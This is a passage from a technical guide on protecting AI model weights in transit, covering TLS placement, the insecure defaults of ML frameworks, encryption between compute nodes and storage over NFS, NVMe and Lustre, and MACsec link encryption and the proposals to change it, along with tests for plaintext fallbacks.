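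Hurst explains that Google chose P-256 because its signatures are smaller and faster to verify, which matters across billions of short web connections. Signature size matters much less for model transfers. With ML-DSA-65, the middle of the three standard sizes, each side sends about 14 kilobytes for a workload's certificate, an intermediate certificate and the handshake signature, which is negligible next to a 5-gigabyte shard.

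### Where to run TLS

The application can run TLS itself, through a library such as OpenSSL. It then gets the other side's identity directly and can check it against the permissions for a particular model. The weights also stay encrypted until they reach the program that needs them. But every team has to configure certificates, renewal and checks correctly in its own program.

A service mesh moves that work into proxies. In the usual design, such as Istio with the Envoy proxy, a small proxy runs beside each program and intercepts its traffic. The proxies connect to each other over mutual TLS. Traffic between a program and its own proxy is unencrypted, but it doesn't leave the machine. The mesh issues and renews the certificates, and administrators can set rules for every service in one place. Some newer designs use one proxy per machine, which saves memory, but a single process then holds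 the keys of every workload there.

With kernel TLS, the application performs the handshake and then gives the session keys to the operating system's kernel, which encrypts the records. The kernel can send a shard from disk without copying it into the application's memory. Some network cards can take over the encryption, leaving the processor very little work. Long connections need testing because older Linux kernels could not change keys on a kernel TLS connection, and some cards may still not support key changes.

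| Place | Where plain data exists | Who checks identity | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Inside the application | The application | Registries and control services |
| Mesh proxy | Application, proxy and the local connection between them | The proxy, by service | Commands and small requests |
| Kernel | Application or file cache, and kernel | The application, during the handshake | Large files |
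| Network card | Everywhere on the machine up to the card | The application, during the handshake | Large files at the highest speeds |

Terabyte transfers often bypass the proxies. A proxy reads every byte from the application and writes it out again, which adds copying on both machines. Envoy also handles each connection on a single thread, so the speed of one processor core limits each connection. If a core can copy and encrypt 2 gigabytes a second, a single connection takes 1,000 seconds to transfer the example model, compared with 40 seconds on a full 400 Gb/s link. Sixteen connections could cut the time to about a minute, but they would occupy 16 cores on each machine, and inference servers need those cores for other work.

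In a common compromise, only the request goes through the mesh. The registry checks the inference server's identity and returns a signed link for each shard, and the server downloads the shards directly from storage over TLS. Anyone who holds a link can download that shard without the server's certificate. If the server writes its links to a log, anyone who can read the log and reach the storage can download the weights. The links should therefore expire within minutes, and the storage should accept them only from the inference servers' network.

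### What machine-learning software leaves unprotected

A company may protect its registry carefully and still run training and inference software that accepts commands from anyone on the same network. PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, has a distributed package that lets many machines work on one job. The machines' worker processes find each other through a small shared database called TCPStore, which neither authenticates them nor encrypts their messages. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs, has no encryption of its own for the weights and gradients it carries. Ray, which distributes jobs across a cluster, supports mutual TLS for its internal messages, but operators have to turn it on. Anyone who can reach Ray's job submission interface can run code on the cluster unless the operator has added authentication.

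vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, uses several of these components. The project's documentation, vLLM's *Security*, describes all communication between its machines as insecure by default and tells operators to put them on an isolated network. This covers PyTorch's messages, the traffic that splits a model across machines, and transfers of the KV cache, the intermediate results that a model keeps from the text it has already processed.

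Managed services can have similar gaps. Customers' requests to SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, travel over TLS, but AWS's *Protecting Data in Transit with Encryption* lists two kinds of unencrypted training traffic inside the service: commands from the control plane to the training machines, which AWS says contain no customer data, and traffic between the machines in a distributed training job. Customers can encrypt the traffic between machines, though AWS warns that training may take longer and cost more.

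| Software | Traffic between machines | Default | What an operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch distributed | Worker addresses, set-up messages, model data | No authentication or encryption | Isolated network; IPsec between the machines |
| NCCL | Weights and gradients | No encryption | Isolated network; encryption in the network hardware |
| Ray | Job commands and data | Mutual TLS off | Turn on TLS; restrict access to the job interface |
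| vLLM | KV cache, set-up messages, model data | Insecure | Isolated network; firewall on every port it opens |
| SageMaker training | Commands and training data | No encryption inside the service | Turn on encryption between training machines |

Isolation is hard to get right, as a flaw in vLLM shows. The flaw, listed in the OSV database as *CVE-2025-47277*, affects versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 when they use one optional method of transferring the KV cache. Operators gave the transfer service a private network address and could reasonably expect it to listen only there. According to GitLab's advisory, PyTorch's TCPStore listened on all of the machine's network interfaces regardless of that address. An attacker who reached the service could send malicious data and take control of the server. Operators who had followed the instructions were still exposed unless a firewall blocked the port.

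OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* describes a vulnerability in vLLM's older engine when it runs one model across several machines. The secondary machines connect to the primary one and unpack its messages unsafely, so an attacker who controls the primary machine, or impersonates it on the network, may be able to run code on the others. The developers decided against a fix because it was invasive and the older engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advise anyone still using that engine to secure the network.

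In both cases, mutual TLS would have blocked attackers without a valid certificate. It would not have stopped an attacker on a machine that had one, because the receiving program would still have unpacked the malicious data. Preventing this requires a message format that cannot carry executable code.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* advises operators to assume that an intruder is already inside, but vLLM's advice depends on keeping intruders out of the network. Operators can reduce that dependence by turning on TLS where the software supports it and putting the remaining TCP traffic inside IPsec. They should also list every port a running job has opened and try to connect to each from a machine outside the job, a test that would have exposed the TCPStore problem.

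### Common failures and how to test for them

A badly configured deployment of mutual TLS usually works perfectly for legitimate users, so the tests have to imitate someone who should fail.

| Failure | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive mode accepts plaintext | None for users; mesh statistics may show some unencrypted connections | Send a plain HTTP request from a machine with no proxy; the connection should fail |
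| TLS ends at a load balancer | Registry logs show the load balancer's address for every client | Capture traffic between the load balancer and the registry; it should be unreadable |
| Any certificate from the authority works | Unexpected workloads in the access log, if the log records identities | Request a shard with the monitoring service's certificate; the registry should refuse |
| Certificate expires during a job | The job runs for hours, then fails when it reconnects | Run a test job with ten-minute certificates for an hour and force it to reconnect |

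Permissive mode lets companies adopt a mesh gradually. A proxy in this mode accepts both mutual TLS and plaintext, so services without a proxy keep working. Istio starts in permissive mode. If an operator never switches to strict mode, traffic between services with proxies is encrypted, but those services still accept unauthenticated plaintext connections from any other client that can reach them. A packet capture between two services with proxies won't reveal this problem, because it will show only encrypted traffic.

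Load balancers that terminate TLS often pass the client's identity to the registry in an HTTP header. If the registry trusts this header from any sender, an attacker who can reach the registry directly can impersonate the chat service by putting its name in the header. A second test is to bypass the load balancer and send the registry a request with a forged header. The registry should accept the header only over a mutual TLS connection from the load balancer.

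Testers should request a small file as well as open a connection. In TLS 1.3, the client finishes its side of the handshake before the server has checked the client's certificate, so a testing tool can report a successful connection moments before the server rejects it. A registry may also refuse the test certificate because it has expired rather than because it lacks permission, so testers should first check that the same certificate works for something it is allowed to do.

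TLS normally checks certificates only during the handshake, so an expired certificate can go unnoticed while connections stay open. Suppose a training program reads its certificate file only at startup. The agent renews the file every half hour, so monitoring shows a valid certificate on disk, and the program's open connections keep working. Three days later a switch restarts, the program tries to reconnect with a certificate that expired on the first afternoon, and a job on thousands of accelerators stops. To prevent this, the program has to reload its certificate after each renewal, and alarms should be based on the certificate the program presents rather than the file on disk.

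If a registry checks permissions only when a connection opens, a workload that connected on Monday can still download weights over the same connection on Thursday, even if an administrator removed its permission on Tuesday. The registry should check permissions for every shard it sends and close connections after a fixed time, such as an hour.

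## Encrypting traffic between compute nodes and storage

Training jobs usually write checkpoints to a shared file system or an object store rather than to a model registry. Each has its own way to encrypt the connection, which an administrator often has to turn on. Companies may call this storage encrypted because the disks are, even when the weights cross the network in plaintext.

### From accelerator memory to disk

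When the example model's training job saves its hourly 14 TB checkpoint, each server copies its share from accelerator memory to main memory, where the training program arranges it into shards. The server then sends the shards through its network card and several switches to a storage server, which holds them briefly in memory before writing them to disk.

Encryption at rest usually happens only in that last step. For example, Red Hat's *Encryption and Key Management* describes how Ceph, an open-source storage system, encrypts the volumes on its storage servers. These servers must receive readable weights before encrypting them. This encryption protects weights on a stolen disk but not weights crossing a tapped cable.

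| Where the weights are | Encryption at rest only | At rest and in transit | Encrypted by the training server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training server's memory | Readable | Readable | Readable until the program encrypts them |
| Cables and switches | Readable | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Storage server's memory | Readable | Readable | Encrypted |
| Disk | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Cloud customers have to check for both kinds of encryption. Alibaba Cloud lists them as separate features of its parallel file system. Encryption in transit depends on a TLS proxy that starts on the customer's machine when the machine mounts the file system.

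The main ways to encrypt the connection are:

| Connection | Who proves their identity | Who holds the keys | How plaintext happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS to object storage | Server by certificate, client by signing each request | Server holds its private key; client holds an access key | Client uses an HTTP address and the store accepts it |
| NFS over TLS | Server; client machine only with mutual TLS | Each machine holds its own private key | Neither side insists on TLS |
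| NFS with Kerberos privacy | User and server | Kerberos server, users and storage servers | Mount uses a weaker mode |
| NVMe over TCP with TLS | Both machines, by a shared key | Both machines | Both sides permit connections without TLS |
| Lustre with shared keys | Client group and servers | Every machine in the group | Operator picks a mode that doesn't encrypt |
| WEKA | Users, if the file system requires it | Storage cluster and key-management service | Operator creates the file system without encryption |

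### Object storage

Guo and Tomlinson describe object storage as the backbone of storage in AI data centres. A client writes a shard with a PUT request and reads it with a GET request. Both are HTTP requests, so TLS protects them just as it protects a download from the registry.

Many object stores can accept both HTTP and HTTPS, so a client mistakenly configured with an HTTP address may send a shard unencrypted without an error. On Amazon S3, administrators can reject these requests with a bucket policy that denies access when `aws:SecureTransport` is false. But the client may send part of the shard before it receives the refusal, so it should also reject HTTP addresses itself.

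### NFS

NFS is a common protocol for mounting a shared file system over a network. Its traffic is unencrypted by default, according to Red Hat's *Configuring an NFS server with TLS support*. In the default security mode, the client sends a numeric user ID and the server accepts it without verifying it.

Kerberos, an older system for authenticating users, offers three stronger modes, which the Linux manual page *exports(5)* lists. `krb5` only authenticates the user, `krb5i` also detects changes to the data, and `krb5p` also encrypts it, so only `krb5p` hides the weights from an eavesdropper. According to Myklebust and Lever's *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default*, `krb5p` is hard to use at scale because administrators have to give every client machine its own key, including short-lived ones. Each user's messages also have a different encryption key, which makes it impractical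 to move encryption to dedicated hardware.

Myklebust and Lever specify a way to run NFS over TLS 1.3. The client first sends an unencrypted probe asking whether the server supports TLS. If the reply contains the word STARTTLS, the client and server begin a TLS handshake on the same connection. An in-path attacker can alter this reply so that the server appears not to support TLS. A client configured to use TLS only when it is available will then continue unencrypted, while one configured to require TLS will disconnect.

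Unless an administrator sets the `xprtsec` option, a Linux NFS server with TLS enabled still accepts plaintext clients, and clients usually don't use TLS, according to the *nfs(5)* manual page. Every checkpoint can therefore still travel in plaintext even after an administrator installs certificates on every machine. Setting `xprtsec=mtls` on both sides prevents this, because the server then rejects clients without a certificate and the client refuses to mount if it can't establish a TLS session.

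The weaker setting, `xprtsec=tls`, encrypts the traffic but doesn't authenticate the client machine. By default, NFS accepts the user ID a client sends, so anyone who can reach the server can claim the training job's user ID and read its checkpoints. Mutual TLS restricts access to approved machines, but an attacker with full control of one of them can still claim most other users' IDs.

Commercial storage can have similar defaults. NetApp's *Configure NFS over TLS* warns that turning on TLS doesn't block plaintext clients until an administrator adds a rule that allows only TLS. NetApp also found that the TLS software in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.7 never sends the client's certificate, so mutual TLS fails until the operator installs a newer version. Another setting relaxes the check that ties the server's certificate to its network interface. The system doesn't display that setting's value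 afterwards, so an auditor can't confirm from the configuration that the check is on.

### NVMe over TCP

NVMe over TCP lets a server use a remote disk as if it were local. Its TLS option uses a secret key that both machines already share, instead of certificates. The NVM Express (2024) specification ties each key to the names of one client machine and one storage system, and the storage system rejects a connection if the names don't match.

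Oracle says that administrators using its UEK8 Linux kernel have to copy these keys to both machines manually, and that the specification doesn't define how. Newer kernels can generate keys during authentication instead. A manually shared key does have an advantage if the elliptic curves in doubt since December turn out to be broken. TLS mixes the shared key into the session keys, so an eavesdropper who breaks the curve still can't decrypt recorded traffic without the shared key.

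The client and the storage system can each disable, permit or require TLS. A client that permits it checks the storage system's discovery log, a list of available disks and their security settings. If TLS fails and the log doesn't mark it as required, the client may connect without it. An attacker on the network path could trigger this fallback by blocking the TLS handshake, and could also edit the log if the client fetched it unencrypted. Both sides should therefore require TLS.

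Support for TLS between compute nodes and storage is still limited. Red Hat's *Configuring an NVMe/TCP host using TLS with Pre-Shared-Keys* covers a feature that is still a technology preview in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10. NetApp lets administrators require TLS for each client but doesn't support hardware offload, so the storage system's processors have to do the encryption.

### Parallel file systems

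A parallel file system spreads files across many storage servers so that thousands of machines can write at once. Lustre, a widely used open-source example, has several shared-key modes, which all stop machines without the key from mounting the file system. According to Lustre Wiki's *Shared Secret Key Authentication And Encryption*, only the `skpi` mode encrypts traffic. The `ski` mode detects changes to all traffic, while `ska` detects changes to commands but not to bulk data. Since the weights travel as bulk data, an attacker on the network path could alter them undetected in `ska` mode.

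Lustre also supports Kerberos, which gives each client and server its own identity. *Lustre Security* (Buisson, 2019) shows how administrators can set the protection separately for each network and direction of traffic. They have to check every combination, because encrypting traffic on the Ethernet network doesn't encrypt it on the InfiniBand network. The mode in Buisson's example, `krb5n`, authenticates machines but doesn't encrypt traffic, so an operator who copies the commands unchanged will still send weights in plaintext.

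WEKA, which sells a parallel file system, says its client software encrypts data on the application server, so the data crosses the network and is stored on disk as ciphertext. The storage system still has access to the keys, however. According to WEKA's *Manage KMS*, the system uses an outside key-management service to decrypt its file-system keys at startup, then works with them in memory. An attacker with full control of the storage cluster could probably obtain them.

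### Storage over RDMA

Many clusters use RDMA for fast storage, where the TLS options above don't apply. Myklebust and Lever define NFS over TLS only for TCP and UDP, and leave RDMA traffic to be protected at a lower layer. Oracle says NVMe's TLS option works only over TCP. Red Hat's NVMe authentication isn't available over RDMA either, according to *Configuring NVMe over fabrics using NVMe/TCP*. A storage team that switches from TCP to RDMA for speed can therefore lose both TLS encryption and NVMe authentication.

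Lustre's encryption and NFS's Kerberos mode can still work over RDMA because software encrypts each message before it reaches the network card, although this loses much of RDMA's speed. The CPU can't encrypt the weights when the hardware moves them directly between storage and accelerator memory, as NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage does, because they never pass through it. The network card or the accelerator has to encrypt them instead.

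### Encrypting before the data leaves the machine

The training server can instead encrypt each shard before handing it to the storage software. The network and the storage system then handle only ciphertext, whichever protocol carries it. The usual design is envelope encryption, which uses one key to encrypt the data and another to encrypt that key:

1. The training job asks a key-management service (KMS) for a data key for checkpoint 42. The KMS returns a readable copy and a wrapped copy, which it has encrypted with a master key that never leaves the service.
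2. The training servers derive a separate key for each shard from the data key and a new random value. They encrypt the shard with AES-GCM in 4-megabyte chunks.
3. They store the encrypted shards with the random values and the wrapped key, then erase the readable keys.
4. A server that needs the checkpoint sends the wrapped key to the KMS, which checks the server's identity and permissions before returning the readable key. A stricter KMS also demands attestation.

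With separate shard keys, thousands of servers can each count nonces from zero without repeating one under the same key. The new random value also protects a server that crashes halfway through a shard and restarts with slightly different contents.

Each chunk's authentication tag should cover the checkpoint number, shard name and chunk position, so that a storage attacker can't swap chunks unnoticed. Anyone who can read the checkpoint has the key needed to forge these tags, so the loading server still needs a signed manifest to verify who wrote it.

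Companies can often encrypt traffic between compute nodes and storage with existing software. Apache Hadoop's file system, for example, uses envelope encryption. It gives each file its own data key, stores only an encrypted copy of that key, and uses a separate server to decrypt it. Lustre also has client-side encryption, and Simmons posted documentation for it in 2020. Buyers should check where the encryption happens, because Alibaba Cloud also uses envelope encryption for data at rest but encrypts on the server.

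The main drawback is dependence on the KMS. If the service is down when a training job fails, the job can't load its last checkpoint and thousands of accelerators may sit idle. If the company loses the master key, it loses every checkpoint encrypted under that key. The KMS therefore needs several servers and a tested backup, and the backup must be at least as well protected as the weights. Fetching the next data key an hour early lets the job keep saving checkpoints during a short outage.

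Partial reads also become harder. A server may need only 10 megabytes of a 5-gigabyte shard, for example when a job restarts on a different number of accelerators. If the shard has a single authentication tag, the server must read all 5 gigabytes to verify them. If each 4-megabyte chunk has its own tag, the server reads at most 16 megabytes, and the tags add about 20 kilobytes to the shard.

Deduplication, in which storage keeps only one copy of identical data, stops working because the same weights produce different ciphertext under different keys. This matters little for hourly training checkpoints, since almost every value changes between them, but more for a finished model with many variants. Ten variants that each change 5% of the 2 TB model could take up 3 TB with deduplication, including the original, but need 22 TB once encrypted. Ciphertext doesn't compress well either, so the training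 server has to compress the data before encrypting it.

### Processor time for a 14 TB checkpoint

Encryption and transmission can overlap, so the slower of the two determines how long the write takes:

```
write time = max(280 s, 14 TB / (cores × rate per core))
```

AES-GCM speed varies between processors. For planning, the table assumes that a recent server core processes 5 gigabytes per second when it only runs AES-GCM, and 2 gigabytes per second when it also has to copy data. Engineers can measure the first rate on their own machines with `openssl speed -evp aes-256-gcm`.

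| Cores | Encryption time at 2 GB/s per core | Encryption time at 5 GB/s per core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 s | 2,800 s |
| 16 | 438 s | 175 s |
| 64 | 109 s | 44 s |

Encryption needs 25 cores at the lower rate, or 10 at the higher one, to keep up with the 280-second network transfer. A single core at the lower rate takes almost two hours per checkpoint, so it would fall behind a job that saves one every hour.

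Training clusters have far more cores than this. If 500 servers share the work, each encrypts 28 gigabytes, which takes one core 14 seconds at the lower rate. The storage servers are more likely to be the bottleneck, because there are fewer of them. If 20 storage servers receive the data over TLS, each decrypts 700 gigabytes, which takes one core 350 seconds. Client-side encryption avoids this work because the storage servers never decrypt the shards.

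Real systems can be much slower than the cipher alone. In a 2018 mailing-list post, Mark reported that turning on Lustre's `skpi` mode cut read speed by 81% and write speed by 53%. The same drop in write speed would increase the example checkpoint's write time from 280 seconds to about ten minutes. The test used small cloud machines with one storage server and software encryption, so it is weak evidence about current hardware. Still, the slowdown is a good reason to measure a complete checkpoint write before choosing a method.

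### Testing for plaintext

As with a service mesh in permissive mode, the tester has to attempt a plaintext connection, here from a machine that normally has access:

```
# NFS
mount -t nfs -o vers=4.2,xprtsec=none storage-7:/checkpoints /mnt/test

# Object storage
aws s3 cp s3://checkpoints/test.txt . --endpoint-url http://objects.lab.example

# NVMe over TCP
nvme connect -t tcp -a 10.0.0.7 -s 4420 -n nqn.checkpoints
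```

All three commands should fail without encryption and work with it. If the unencrypted NFS mount succeeds, the tester should try to read a file, because some servers don't refuse access until then.

The *ganesha-tls-config* manual page for NFS-Ganesha, another NFS server, lists the expected result for each combination of settings. A server that requires TLS should reject a plaintext mount with "Permission denied". A server that requires mutual TLS should also refuse a client that uses `xprtsec=tls`, so attempting that mount is a useful second test.

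For NVMe, the discovery log should show `treq: required` and `sectype: tls13`. These entries only advertise the policy, so the connection attempt is still necessary. Buyers can also ask vendors for their results on UNH-IOL's *NVMe TCP Transport Conformance Test Suite* (2026), which includes a case called "Secure Channel Required but Not Established".

Lustre, WEKA and RDMA storage need a different test. The tester writes a file of random bytes, captures the traffic, and searches the capture for several short sequences from the file. Random bytes work better than repeated text, which compression could hide. The capture should come from a switch port that copies the traffic, because an ordinary capture on the server may miss RDMA transfers.

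## Encrypting individual network links with MACsec

MACsec encrypts every Ethernet frame (Ethernet's unit of data) on a single cable, whatever software sent it, so it covers traffic that TLS misses, such as storage over RDMA and NCCL's messages between GPUs. The network hardware at each end of the cable encrypts and decrypts the frames, so applications need no changes. MACsec only works on Ethernet, so InfiniBand and NVLink need other methods.

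### What MACsec adds to a frame

An ordinary frame starts with the hardware addresses, or MAC addresses, of the receiving and sending devices. A two-byte type code and the payload follow. MACsec, which the IEEE standardised in 2006 as 802.1AE, inserts a security tag after the addresses, encrypts everything behind the tag, and appends an integrity check value (ICV), which is the authentication tag from AES-GCM. The sizes below are in bytes:

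```
Ordinary: destination 6 | source 6 | type 2 | payload 1,500 | checksum 4
MACsec:   destination 6 | source 6 | tag 16 | encrypted type and payload 1,502 | ICV 16 | checksum 4
```

The security tag has five fields. The example values come from a sample frame by Seaman (2011), in *MACsec Test Vectors*.

| Field | Bytes | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EtherType | 2 | 88 E5 | Marks the frame as MACsec |
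| Control bits and association number | 1 | 22 | Shows whether the frame is encrypted and which key the sender used |
| Short length | 1 | 2A | Gives the length of the protected data if it is under 48 bytes (here 42); otherwise zero |
| Packet number | 4 | B2 C2 84 65 | Makes the nonce unique and exposes replayed frames |
| Secure channel identifier | 8 | 12 15 35 24 C0 89 5E 81 | Identifies the sender |

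An eavesdropper on the cable can't read the weights, the IP addresses or the type of traffic, but can read the MAC addresses and the tag, and measure the size and timing of frames. In a routed network, the MAC addresses identify only the devices at the two ends of that cable. The ICV also covers the MAC addresses and the tag, so the receiver discards a frame if an attacker changes an address.

The tag and ICV add 32 bytes to each frame. If the cable connects just two devices, the sender can leave out the 8-byte identifier, because the receiver can work it out from the source address. The tag and ICV then add 24 bytes.

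A link can run MACsec and still expose its data. According to Seaman's *Suggestion for amendment to IEEE Std 802.1AE* (2025), every device that follows the standard must support a mode that authenticates frames without encrypting them. The control byte in the example is 22, which means the frame is only authenticated; 2E would mean it is also encrypted. Another setting, the confidentiality offset, leaves the first 30 or 50 bytes after the tag readable. Thirty bytes are enough to expose the IP addresses, so the offset should be 0 on links that carry weights.

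### Agreeing on keys and replacing them

The two ends get their keys through MACsec Key Agreement (MKA), which the IEEE defines in a companion standard, 802.1X. They start with a shared secret, the connectivity association key (CAK). An administrator can install it on both devices, or the devices can derive it from a TLS handshake in which each presents a certificate. From the CAK, each device derives one key that authenticates MKA messages and another that encrypts the session keys inside them. The devices elect one of themselves as key server. Seaman (2025), in *MKA optimization for group CAs*, shows the exchange between a key server and one other device:

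1. The key server sends a message with a random 96-bit identifier, a message number and a check value that only a holder of the CAK can compute.
2. The other device verifies the check value and replies with its own identifier. It also repeats the key server's identifier and message number, which proves that the reply is new and not a recording.
3. The key server generates a session key, the secure association key (SAK), encrypts it, and sends it.
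4. The other device installs the SAK and reports that it is ready. Both now send encrypted frames.

Replacing a SAK doesn't interrupt traffic. The key server sends the new key under a different association number, and each device first installs it for receiving only. Once all the devices have reported that they can receive with the new key, the key server starts sending with it and the others follow. The association number in each frame's tag identifies which key to use, so devices can still read frames that were sent under the old key and are still in transit.

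The key server also issues a new SAK whenever a device joins or leaves. Otherwise, a switch that restarted its packet numbers after a reboot would repeat nonces. The switch also chooses a new random identifier when it restarts. If it reused the old one, an attacker could replay recorded MKA messages and make the switch install an old SAK. Switches therefore need a good source of random numbers soon after starting.

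New session keys don't protect old traffic if the CAK leaks. Someone who records a link for a month and then extracts its CAK from a discarded switch can decrypt every SAK in the recording and use those keys to decrypt the month's traffic. Each link should have its own CAK, and operators should erase the keys from retired switches. A randomly generated CAK, like NVMe's shared keys, doesn't depend on the elliptic curves whose security is in doubt, but a CAK derived from a TLS handshake does unless both devices support a hybrid key exchange.

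NIAP's *PP-Module for MACsec Ethernet Encryption* (2026) lists what a device has to do to pass the US government's evaluation of commercial security products. It requires a configurable lifetime for each CAK and 256-bit AES keys, although the MACsec standard's default is 128-bit. Buyers can ask vendors whether a product has passed evaluation against this version.

### Running out of packet numbers

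In the original design, the nonce consists of the 8-byte identifier and the 4-byte packet number. The identifier doesn't change, so a sender can protect at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, frames with one key. The time until the numbers run out is:

```
time = 2^32 × (payload + 70 bytes) × 8 / link speed
```

The 70 bytes are the MAC addresses (12), the tag (16), the type code (2), the ICV (16), the checksum (4), and the gap and start signal that Ethernet puts between frames (20).

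| Payload | 100 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 bytes (the minimum) | 40 s | 10 s | 5 s |
| 1,500 bytes | 9 min | 2 min 15 s | 67 s |
| 9,000 bytes | 52 min | 13 min | 6.5 min |

*GCM Cipher Suites with Extended Packet Numbering* (Seaman, 2011) gives a little over 2 seconds as the time to send 2³² of the smallest frames at 400 Gb/s. That is too low, because at 64 bytes each they take 5.5 seconds even without gaps between frames or MACsec overhead.

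A sender that runs out of packet numbers has to stop until it gets a new key. *MKA pending PN exhaustion* (Seaman, 2017) describes how the key server avoids this by replacing the key when three quarters of the numbers have been used. At 400 Gb/s with 1,500-byte payloads, the server replaces the key every 101 seconds, 34 seconds before the numbers would run out. With the smallest frames, that margin shrinks to 2.5 seconds, and devices normally report their packet numbers only every 2 seconds. A software upgrade on a switch can suspend MKA for about a minute, which is longer than either margin.

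Extended packet numbering (XPN) removes the problem by lengthening the packet number to 64 bits. The frame stays the same size because the tag still carries only the lower 32 bits, and both ends track the upper 32. When the number in the tag wraps from FFFFFFFF to 00000000, the receiver adds one to the upper half. After an interruption of more than about 2 seconds, the receiver may have missed a wrap, and it then gets the upper half from MKA.

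AES-GCM works best with a 96-bit nonce, which is too short to hold both a 64-bit identifier and a 64-bit packet number. XPN therefore replaces the identifier in the nonce with a 32-bit one that the key server assigns, and XORs the result with a value called a salt. At 400 Gb/s, the packet numbers last about 18,000 years with 1,500-byte payloads and 1,400 years with the smallest frames.

*802.1AEbw-2013* (IEEE 802.1, 2013) added XPN to the standard as an option. Operators have to select it, usually under the name GCM-AES-XPN-256, and both ends of the link must support it. It is the right choice for any link of 100 Gb/s or more.

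Keys should still change on a timer, for instance every hour. A 400 Gb/s link at full load would reach the TLS limit of 389 gigabytes per key in 8 seconds, but that limit is very conservative. Even with hourly keys, an attacker's chance of telling the encrypted traffic from random data is far below one in a billion.

### Cables are safe, switches are not

MACsec is a good defence against someone who taps a cable. An attacker can read a fibre by bending it until some light escapes (Cheng and Wang, 2026, *Discussion of Ethernet Link Security for Inter-Datacenter Interconnection*), but with MACsec that light carries only ciphertext. The hardware encrypts at the full speed of the link, and operators don't have to configure TLS in each program or find out which programs don't use it.

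Cheng and Wang also note that MACsec doesn't protect some Ethernet control frames, including pause frames, which make the device at the other end briefly stop sending. An attacker who can insert frames could use pause frames to slow down a training job. This weakness is minor because it reveals no weights and the same attacker could unplug the cable.

The main weakness, shared by all hop-by-hop protection, is that every router or routing switch along the way decrypts the traffic. *MACsec Enhanced* (Bidgoli, Clayton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router that copies the decrypted traffic to an unprotected port. Switches have this feature, called port mirroring, for troubleshooting. An attacker with an administrator's password for one switch can turn it on with a short command and collect plaintext copies of every shard that passes through, while the MACsec statistics on every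 cable look normal.

MACsec therefore lets a company remove the exception for unencrypted cables from its inventory, but the company has to list every switch as a place where the weights are readable and every switch administrator as someone who can read them. An alarm for any new mirroring session is easy to set up and worth having.

If the switches between two servers forward frames by MAC address alone, however, the servers can run MACsec with each other and the switches need no keys. Large clusters usually route by IP address, so few of them can use MACsec this way.

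### Proposals to change link encryption

Engineers have complained to IEEE 802.1, the committee responsible for the MACsec standard, that the protocol is too slow for AI clusters and that it exposes data in every router.

In July 2024, Cheng, Wang and Yang gave a presentation, *New Requirements and Challenges of Network Link Security*, to Nendica, a group that explores ideas before standards work begins. They argued that AI data centres need to protect internal traffic because it can reveal models and their parameters, and that MACsec offers adequate security but not adequate performance. It adds more than 100 nanoseconds of delay at 400 Gb/s, and with 64-byte frames it leaves only 72.4% of the bandwidth usable. They wanted a delay of a few nanoseconds and more than 95% usable bandwidth. The 72.4% figure is a worst case. The same calculation gives 98% with 1,500-byte payloads, so the bandwidth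 loss is no reason to send weights unencrypted. The delay matters more for training, where accelerators often wait for each other's messages.

In *Consideration on a new solution of network link security* (2024), Cheng, Wang and Yang propose an alternative to MACsec called PHYsec, which encrypts the bit stream at Ethernet's physical layer, below the level of frames. It would also hide pause frames and the length of every frame. They put the encryption in the optical modules that plug into switches, so that existing equipment could use it. They expected a delay of tens of nanoseconds, and no loss of bandwidth because the encryption parameters fit into padding that Ethernet already sends.

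Part of PHYsec's speed comes from leaving out the integrity check. A MACsec receiver has to wait for a whole frame before it can verify the ICV, while a PHYsec receiver decrypts each 16 bytes as they arrive. Cheng, Wang and Lyu (2024), in *Follow-up Discussion of Link security*, argue that the physical layer's error correction would reveal tampering, and that an attacker couldn't make precise changes without knowing where each frame begins. This is weak protection against an in-path attacker, because Ethernet's error checks use no secret key, so an attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext can also work out how to correct the checksum. Finding the right bit would be difficult, but that difficulty doesn't replace an authentication tag. With PHYsec, the switches would also still handle plaintext.

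Nendica suggested taking the idea to 802.3, the committee in charge of Ethernet's physical layer. In 2025 the China Mobile engineers turned to links between data centres and changed the design to use AES-GCM with an integrity check. In January 2026, Cheng and Wang asked the 802.1 Security Task Group, which maintains MACsec, to begin work on a standard. The proposal isn't on the agendas for the group's May and July meetings.

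Work on the complaint about routers is further along. Bidgoli and colleagues, who work for network operators and equipment makers, want to leave the IP header readable and encrypt only what follows it. Routers could then forward packets without decrypting them, and only the first and last routers would need the keys. The same method would work for MPLS, which many operators use to direct traffic by labels instead of IP addresses.

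This requires several changes to MACsec. MAC addresses change at every router, so the ICV could no longer cover them. MKA messages would have to travel inside IP packets. Packet numbers are harder to manage, because routers often spread one flow over several ports, each with its own encryption engine, and two engines must never use the same number with the same key. At 400 Gb/s, software has only about five seconds to coordinate the lower 32 bits. Bidgoli and colleagues suggest putting a full 64-bit number in the tag and using its top bits to identify the engine, though they concede that resizing this field may be difficult.

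In an AI cluster, the proposal would hide weights from the switches in the middle. The cables between the servers and the first and last routers would still need their own protection, unless the servers' network cards supported the new format. A company that needs end-to-end protection now can use IPsec, which already provides it for IP packets.

The Security Task Group discussed the idea in May 2026 as "MACsec for MPLS" (IEEE 802.1, *May 2026 Interim Session*, 2026). The group's chair instead suggested a separate standard in *MAC Data Security* (Seaman, 2026), which would leave MACsec unchanged and keep the existing tag, including its 32-bit number field. The project would come up for approval in November under the schedule in IEEE 802.1's *July 2026 Plenary Session* (2026).

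Even after a project is approved, products take a long time to follow. Seaman suggested a much simpler change, adding a lightweight cipher called Ascon, in April 2025, but it did not get conditional approval for its final round of voting until July 2026 (Glenn, 2026, *P802.1AEef/D2.0 MAC Security*). A company that buys switches in 2027 should choose them for the MACsec they support today.

### Finding links that are not protected

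| Failure | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A "should secure" policy lets plaintext through | The link carries traffic but has no MKA session | Enter a wrong CAK at one end and force a new key agreement; traffic should stop |
| A port lacks MACsec hardware | There are more cables than active sessions | Capture traffic on the cable; every data frame should have the type code 88 E5 |
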